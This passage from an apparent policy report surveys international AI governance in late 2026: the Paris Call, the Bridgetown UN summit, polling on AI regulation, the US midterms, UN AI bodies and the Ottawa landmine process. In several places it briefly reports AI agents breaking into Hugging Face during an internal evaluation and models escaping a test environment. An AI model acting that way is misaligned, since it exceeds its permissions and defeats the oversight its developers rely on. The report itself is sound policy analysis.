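The cause of the increase is much harder to establish. Both comparisons start before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of the rise must reflect nearly four years of ordinary growth in AI use. Only figures for each year in between could show how much the warnings of September 2026 added.

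The counts also combine very different concerns. Ukraine's president spoke about machines that choose targets on the battlefield, while others wanted fairer access to the technology. By 20 November, 32 states had signed the Call for Control, fewer than a quarter of the 135 whose leaders had raised AI. That share is a rough guide to the demand for rules on frontier AI, since states can support the text without signing it, but it is a better guide than the total of 135. Three days before a summit he was helping to promote, Gill cited the 135 speeches as evidence of momentum.

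### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit 21 months earlier. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's official version, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same text and lists those who signed on the day.

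Unlike the Norwegian–Finnish statement, it has both company and government signatories, who make promises about their own conduct. They all commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and a public repository for material such as testing protocols. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and the risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use".

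That last promise covers a stage of development that the Council of Europe's AI convention largely exempts. It is also relevant to the summer's incidents, because agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that it contains no shared risk limits. The wording supports the criticism. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which allows a company to carry on as before. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A developer must be able to shut a model down, but the text does not specify when it must do so. The declaration sets no deadlines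 or penalties and gives nobody responsibility for checking compliance.

The signatories also have a reasonable case. Macron argued that AI was advancing fast, that everyone at the meeting shared the diagnosis, and that the participants had made commitments on the three things that mattered most: independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and developers' responsibility. According to the text, clear standards and outside evaluation help build the trust needed for wider adoption, and clear liability rules give companies legal certainty. An agreement that developers sign can also use their technical knowledge immediately, whereas a treaty might take years.

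Two weeks later Macron went further, arguing that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. This would answer CeSIA's objection better than any change of wording, because a developer that refused would lose customers. But the Call has no such condition. Signatory governments would have to pass laws to introduce one, and the principles would need to be precise enough for a court to decide whether a company had accepted them in practice.

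The Dutch government's list for 9 November includes nine states and nine companies. Four of the states (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) were not among the first signatories of the Call for Control. Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies on 10 November. By 20 November there were 17 states and ten developers, and on 23 November Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Musk had called for a slowdown in September, but SpaceX was not on either of the early lists.

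### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

In mid-September a reporter asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, whether the General Assembly would be a good occasion for a summit on AI. Guterres said a summit made sense at the right moment, but there was no time to prepare one for the Assembly. The summit took place on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados, with the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, as co-host. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the programme.

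Guterres used the occasion to ask member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). He described the summit's appeal more modestly to reporters at the close, as a call for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice.

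Three days earlier, Gill had said of the UN framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own national systems for AI safety. The institution in the Call for Control would go much further, setting standards, enabling verification and bringing governments together at a defined danger point. A government that adopted the UN framework would learn how to test a model at home, but it would gain no right to know what a developer in another country was training and no way to check on that country's promises. Guterres did ask for independent oversight, but it is hard to see what an overseer could enforce under a non-regulatory framework.

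The modest design does fit the needs of most UN members. Many cannot test a foreign model or respond to an attack. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Proposals from the summit also give poorer states a reason to take part. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power.

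Mottley offered the most original idea at Bridgetown. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign developer's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. Under the Paris Call the developer holds the switch, and Mottley wants the buyer to have one as well. Barbados is too small to insist on this alone, but a large group of customers with the same clause in their contracts might succeed without a treaty. She also thought a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

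### Whether the commitments got deeper

The table compares the autumn's three texts and proposals. It leaves out the Security Council because its members did not negotiate a joint text there.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | Bridgetown summit, 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies | Mandatory testing before release; independent evaluation | Disclosure of risks; shutdown mechanisms; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Transparency and independent evaluation, as parts of the proposed framework |
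| Duties on states | Common standards; shared reporting of serious incidents | Common evaluation framework; channels for whistleblowers | Talks on a framework; more investment in capacity |
| International institution | UN members to explore creating one | None; reliance on existing networks | None specified, but "independent and credible oversight" |
| Verification | A function of the proposed institution | An urgent aim, with no procedure | No procedure |
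| Capability thresholds | Would trigger a meeting of states; none defined | None | None among the framework's listed elements |
| Deadline | None | None | One year for the framework, at Guterres's request |
| Signatories at launch | 20 states and the European Commission | 9 states and 9 companies | No negotiated text to sign |
| Later signatories | 32 states and the Commission (20 November) | 17 states and 10 developers (20 November); 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders (23 November) | Not applicable |
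| Notable absentees | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India (22 September) | US, China, Google, Meta (10 November) | Not applicable |

The provisions for governments became weaker over the three texts. The first text included the institution, its power to verify and the thresholds, at least as something to explore, and neither later text took them up in that form. Incident reporting also got weaker between September and November, even though all four briefers at the Security Council had asked for it. The changes for companies were mixed. Mandatory testing became evaluation where appropriate, but the shutdown mechanisms and the standard format for published results were new and fairly specific.

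This comparison is a little unfair to the Paris Call. The leaders who signed the Call for Control mostly asked other people to act, which required nothing of them, while those who signed in Paris made promises themselves. Even a weak promise about one's own conduct can change more than a strong demand on someone else. But the companies also made a promise at Seoul in 2024, and theirs was stronger because it had a deadline and included a commitment to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. The Paris Call cites that pledge as groundwork but repeats neither feature.

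The presence of the companies may explain the change better than the usual trade-off, in which a text gets weaker as more states join. That trade-off does not fit very well, since fewer than half as many states signed in Paris on the first day as had signed the Call. A text that OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral all have to sign is unlikely to give outsiders a right to inspect them, but without a record of the drafting, this explanation is a guess.

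Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, saw the Bridgetown summit as a response to her president's Call, and Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The signatories can return to thresholds and verification during the British presidency of the G20 and at the Geneva summit in June 2027, so the policy window has not necessarily closed. The UN framework has a weaker sponsor, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and his one-year deadline will expire under a successor whom the UN had not yet chosen when he set it.

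## Turning public concern into political pressure

The leaders who called for rules on frontier AI in autumn 2026 will need ministries, parties and parliaments to follow them. Public opinion could help, since majorities in many countries want governments to regulate AI, but it has not produced a binding agreement on frontier models, or even many strict national laws. One reason is salience, the weight people give an issue relative to others. A voter can want tough rules for AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices. People also find it much easier to support regulation in general than to accept an international agreement that might slow their own country down.

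### What people want in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Including China makes the comparison unusually good. On average, respondents in each country agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States.

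Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers measure how much each feature adds to a proposal's chances of being chosen. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that put it first about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that favoured innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, roughly three percentage points, and it did not hold in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Chinese preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant. The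 Chinese results are less certain than the others because people in China may answer political questions cautiously.

None of the proposals required anyone to accept drawbacks such as slower growth or foreign inspectors, so even the small preference for international rules might disappear in a real negotiation.

Other American evidence is more encouraging. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents considered US dominance in AI very important but still preferred multinational bodies and public–private partnerships to govern it. In a Future of Life Institute poll (2025), international scientific organisations were among the top choices to decide how advanced AI should develop, well ahead of the companies building it. Americans may see no contradiction between US dominance in AI and international governance of it.

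### How support changes with the cost

Several American polls in 2026 included a trade-off in the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports an academic poll, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports one by the news outlet Politico. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents results from the polling firm Change Research, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) comes from an advocacy group.

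| Poll | Sample | Choice or trade-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | US adults | Independent safety standards for developers, even if AI development slows | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards against other policies, mostly with the strongest objection to each | Mandatory standards beat every alternative |
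| Swartz, April | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter regulation, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter regulation |
| Goddard, September | Americans | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Split; Trump voters especially wanted to keep the lead |

Support remains strong when the only downside is slower progress, but is less certain when a rival might benefit. The two questions about falling behind gave different results, probably because "stricter regulation" sounds less drastic than slowing down. Alarm about AI grew between April and September, so timing alone would have had the opposite effect.

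Neither question offered an agreement that would also bind China, which may have lowered support. In a 2013 experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that support for a hypothetical climate agreement fell as its costs rose and grew as more countries took part. If people think about AI in the same way, polls about a unilateral slowdown understate support for a joint one.

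Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint, though. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers expected. They may want their own military to have AI because they think it is dangerous.

Critics of AI polling are also right that some questions are loaded. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey that made people choose between helping American workers and letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs". Hardly anyone would pick the second option. But people also express concern when the wording is plainer. In the same survey of 6,594 people, 57% said AI was moving too fast and 2% said too slow (Blue Rose Research,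 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar result from an AP-NORC poll in October.

### Widespread worry, low priority

Far more people worry about AI than treat it as a top political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Most of those who expected extinction therefore gave priority to other issues.

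The summer's break-ins and September's warnings did not make AI a leading election issue. In October, fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 3% considered AI the country's most important problem. AI still ranked above crime and gun policy in battleground states, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which collected these figures.

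Europeans had similar priorities a year earlier. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (cited in Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

When an issue has low salience, politicians can ignore majority opinion at little political risk, while a company whose business depends on the rules can employ people full-time to influence them. The lack of a partisan divide makes it even harder for voters to apply pressure. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and Americans expressed little confidence in either party to manage it in the AP-NORC poll. Cross-party agreement would help a treaty get through the US Senate, but voters can't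 easily punish one party for inaction if the other sounds no different on the issue.

But averages can hide a committed minority. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which are rarely among most voters' top five issues but can still swing elections. The comparison is promising but unproven, because those movements took decades to build their voting blocs.

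### The midterm elections of November 2026

The US midterms were the first large test of AI money in politics. Super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, formed two opposing networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and uniform national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

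The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

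In November it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Both networks had impressive win rates, but these mean very little. After the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Public First's only loss was Bores, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But groups can inflate these rates by giving money to candidates who will win anyway, as White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI industry's groups, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In late October, an analysis by The Intercept found that just 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested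 general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but how much AI helped them is disputed. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, from The Information, attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) points to anger over data centres in important races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local contests. The results fit this more cautious view, because most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements.

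Politicians behaved as though AI mattered. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising.

Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Unlike a frontier model, a data centre is a visible building that may raise its neighbours' electricity bills and that residents can vote on directly. The results are therefore weak evidence that the public wants safety rules, and weaker evidence that it wants a treaty. Developers who can't build in one place may also build elsewhere.

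### The industry's arguments

Leading the Future's case for national rules is reasonable on its face, because a developer that sells one model across the country would rather follow one law than fifty, and a small company can afford fewer lawyers than a large one. The group's strategist, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News in a statement that it backs candidates who understand the need for a national framework. The dispute is over what the framework would contain. NOTUS calls "national framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, and reports that bipartisan opposition defeated two attempts in Congress in 2025 to limit those laws. A strong federal standard would answer much of this criticism, but overriding state laws without one would leave developers with fewer duties than before.

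The industry's supporters also argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Many Americans share this concern. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who know more about AI attach more importance to US leadership. Many US voters are also enthusiastic about the technology. In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

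AI companies do not all lobby for the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to WYSU (2026). In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. That suspicion deserves attention, since large developers can more easily absorb the cost of testing. But a rule may be good policy even if it suits the company that asked for it, and lawmakers can exempt small firms from duties meant for frontier models.

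### Petitions, protests and citizens' assemblies

Campaigners have tried to turn public concern into a specific demand. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and on how to enforce those limits. By early December 2026 governments had no such agreement. The closest they had come was the mention of capability thresholds in the Norwegian–Finnish Call for Control. The campaign may have helped spread that idea, but the similarity doesn't prove that it did.

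The statement on superintelligence followed in October 2025 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists supporters from the political right and left, former national security officials and five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, published a poll showing that 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe, or never developed.

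Within a year, the demand had entered electoral politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which 68% of US voters supported in a poll (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, also called for a ban on superintelligent AI. This is more progress than most petitions make, but the statement did not specify which governments should impose the ban or where they should negotiate it.

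Smaller groups can have an effect when they target someone who can respond. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that Leading the Future lost a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for it. In Britain, the protest group PauseAI organised a letter in August 2025 in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Even a voluntary pledge can therefore give protesters a standard to hold a company to.

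Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and make recommendations, have worked best when politicians agreed beforehand to respond. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016 and agreed to consider its findings on abortion. The assembly recommended liberalising the law, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018. An assembly on AI would need a similar promise from a government, or its report could easily go unread.

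### Whether expert warnings work

The September warnings from AI companies clearly reached leaders such as Norway's prime minister, but their effect on the public is harder to see. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI executives. People may distrust a company and still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

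The Quinnipiac poll also found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before the summer's incidents. Making a danger sound closer may not raise concern either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which researchers told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who heard the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed.

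Warnings can change what people think AI is capable of. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival rated its capacity to cause such a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those who read no headlines. That is a small change in belief, and it doesn't show that anyone would vote differently.

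### Extreme risks or present harms

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to emphasise. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the critics' argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by creating hype, attracting investment and letting technology executives dominate the policy debate.

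Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this argument. Headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried people more than extinction did in every group. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. But a parliamentary committee has limited time, and the experiments can't show whether a hearing on extinction takes the place of one on discrimination.

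Some people who worry about extreme risks also prefer to campaign on everyday ones. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations, so they have practical experience but also a strategy to promote. They ran the test before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real example of models escaping control.

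More recent tests suggest that campaigners can combine present harms and possible catastrophes in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants continuously rated what they heard. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure national opinion, but the result is plausible because each step makes the next easier to believe.

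A broad coalition brings in people who care enough to act, and frontier safety badly needs them. But lawmakers can address many of the coalition's concerns separately and without a treaty. They can protect children with age limits and liability rules, help displaced workers with benefits, and restrict data centres through planning law. A government could therefore satisfy most of the coalition without ever regulating how companies develop frontier models. Something similar happened at the AI summits, where commitments on severe risks faded as the summits grew more inclusive.

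The superintelligence statement suggests a way around this, since its very different signatories agreed on a single demand. A coalition for an international agreement could welcome people with many motives and ask for one thing that serves several of those motives. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents is a good candidate because it would be useful after an attack on a hospital, a chatbot's harm to a child, or an AI system's escape from a test environment.

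### Signs that concern has become pressure

By October 2026, political funding had begun to shift toward AI safety. The industry network Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while new pro-safety groups announced millions of dollars in funding. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. These changes should make politicians less afraid that voting for regulation will bring a wave of attack ads. Hashim makes the same argument in Transformer, but its publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, so its writers are not neutral.

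Party positions are changing in different directions. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Democrats have produced many competing bills. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party's large and varied majority to divide over them.

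Votes in legislatures are a better test of political pressure than donations or speeches. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act with minimum federal standards in November, and California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto.

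A strong American law would make an international agreement easier to ratify, because US developers would already be following similar rules, but the agreement would still have to be negotiated. Progress towards one would show in a negotiating mandate that names specific duties, a forum and a date to report back. None of the autumn's declarations contained such a mandate. A campaigner who meets a sympathetic minister can therefore ask who has a mandate to negotiate and what it allows them to offer.

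## Choosing the forum and the first members

A mandate to negotiate must name a forum, and whoever picks the forum largely decides which states write the rules. An organiser can start with every country, which in practice means the United Nations, or with a few willing states that write a text and later open it to others.

Starting with all states gives the rules legitimacy, because each state has a say in what it will have to follow. It also reduces the chance that excluded countries will build a rival system. A small group is usually faster and can accept more demanding obligations, since it doesn't have to win over the most reluctant governments. Neither route guarantees that the states controlling the technology will take part. In 2017, for example, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

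### What the UN's two AI bodies may do

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus that August, sets out their mandates.

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in an annual report and may add shorter briefs. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer.
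- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for up to two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

Neither body may deal with military AI, and the UN describes neither as a regulator. But the resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

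That review is the UN's main opportunity to start work on a treaty. Oweke explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that governments could use it to launch negotiations on a legal instrument, or could decide that the two bodies are ineffective and end the UN's AI mandate. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN is valuable because it is the only platform where every country can help shape the rules. But treaty talks would begin in late 2027 at the earliest, and even if they moved quickly, they would probably not produce a text before 2029.

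The United States opposes this arrangement. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

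### What came out of Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser gave a speech there, although some accounts describe the United States as absent.

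The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of agreement: AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, countries have very unequal capacity, human rights and especially children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few if any governments would disagree with these. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty: including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder.

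Secretary-General Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI, a capacity-building network and a child safety pledge at the meeting (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). His successor will have to find funding and members for these initiatives.

The consultations before Geneva may be more useful to an organiser than the summary. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, more than 500 of which asked for the process to continue, according to IT-Online. Governments, unlike most other groups, put capacity-building ahead of safety. This does not mean they oppose safety rules, but a UN negotiation about frontier safety alone would begin with a subject that many participating governments consider less urgent than their own lack of computers and specialists.

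The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as its co-chairs. As with the AI summits, the substantive work has to happen before the meeting. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed using the months between the sessions for this work, and warned against letting the Dialogue become a series of scripted national statements.

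### A panel that makes no recommendations

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to leave out policy recommendations. According to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, they wanted to keep the work strictly evidence-based and prevent it from becoming politicised.

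Avoiding policy prescriptions is probably wise for a new body that the United States already opposes. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, also avoids them, but since 1992 governments have had a separate climate convention for acting on its findings. AI has no equivalent convention, so nobody has the job of turning the AI panel's evidence into draft rules.

The panel is only useful to negotiators if rival governments trust it, and researchers at Umeå University doubt that it has shown enough independence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) notes that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the panel's report contains no individual declarations. The panel also warns that developers assess their own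 systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues say none of this proves undue influence. They want published declarations, a conflict-of-interest committee and a clear account of how members settle disagreements.

Independence from governments was more contentious when states negotiated the panel's mandate. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some government guidance and a bigger role in nominating experts, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The richer countries largely prevailed. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings need no review or approval by the UN. The AI panel can therefore report every year, but no government has formally accepted its conclusions. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent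 of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

### The G7 as a small group

The G7 is small, and its members include the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD then set up a reporting framework in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks. It publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare companies, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

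G7 members updated the framework in May 2026. The leaders' texts from the Évian summit in France a month later did not mention it. Their most specific AI commitments concerned children and included chatbots that adapt to a user's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the talks.

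The G7's record shows that small groups do not always make deeper commitments. Its leaders' texts need the agreement of all seven governments, one of which rejects binding rules on frontier AI. A group of 30 states could go further than the G7 if it excluded every reluctant government.

### The Ottawa process

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is the best-known case of states leaving a blocked forum. Governments had been negotiating over mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions needed consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to tighter restrictions, which still allowed armies to use mines that deactivate themselves or lie in fenced and marked areas.

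1. In October 1996 Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Fifty attended as full participants and 24 as observers.
2. At the close, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even his allies by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist.
3. Austria wrote a draft, and states discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, took part throughout.
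4. At Brussels in June 1997, 97 states endorsed a declaration that committed them to the goal of a full ban. Endorsement was the condition for taking a full part in the final talks.
5. Those talks took place in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of nine years. The others refused, and it withdrew its proposals.
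6. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

The process took 14 months from the first meeting to signature. The order of the steps mattered because states had to accept the treaty's purpose before they could help write it. A government that wanted to weaken the ban could attend but not block it.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Even so, its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has nearly stopped. The ban also made mines less acceptable among countries outside the treaty, although Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine.

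The analogy with frontier AI is limited. Dozens of countries made landmines and many more used them, so each state that gave them up made some fields safer. With computing power so concentrated in the United States and China, a promise by 120 other countries not to train frontier models would change almost nothing. Mines also had modest military value, whereas governments expect AI to bring wealth and power. Stigma alone is unlikely to make a leading state give up those benefits.

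The Ottawa method suits duties that work even if the leading powers don't join. A group of states could require independent tests of any model sold in their markets, warn one another about attacks by AI agents, or agree not to use AI in certain ways.

### Coalitions of middle powers

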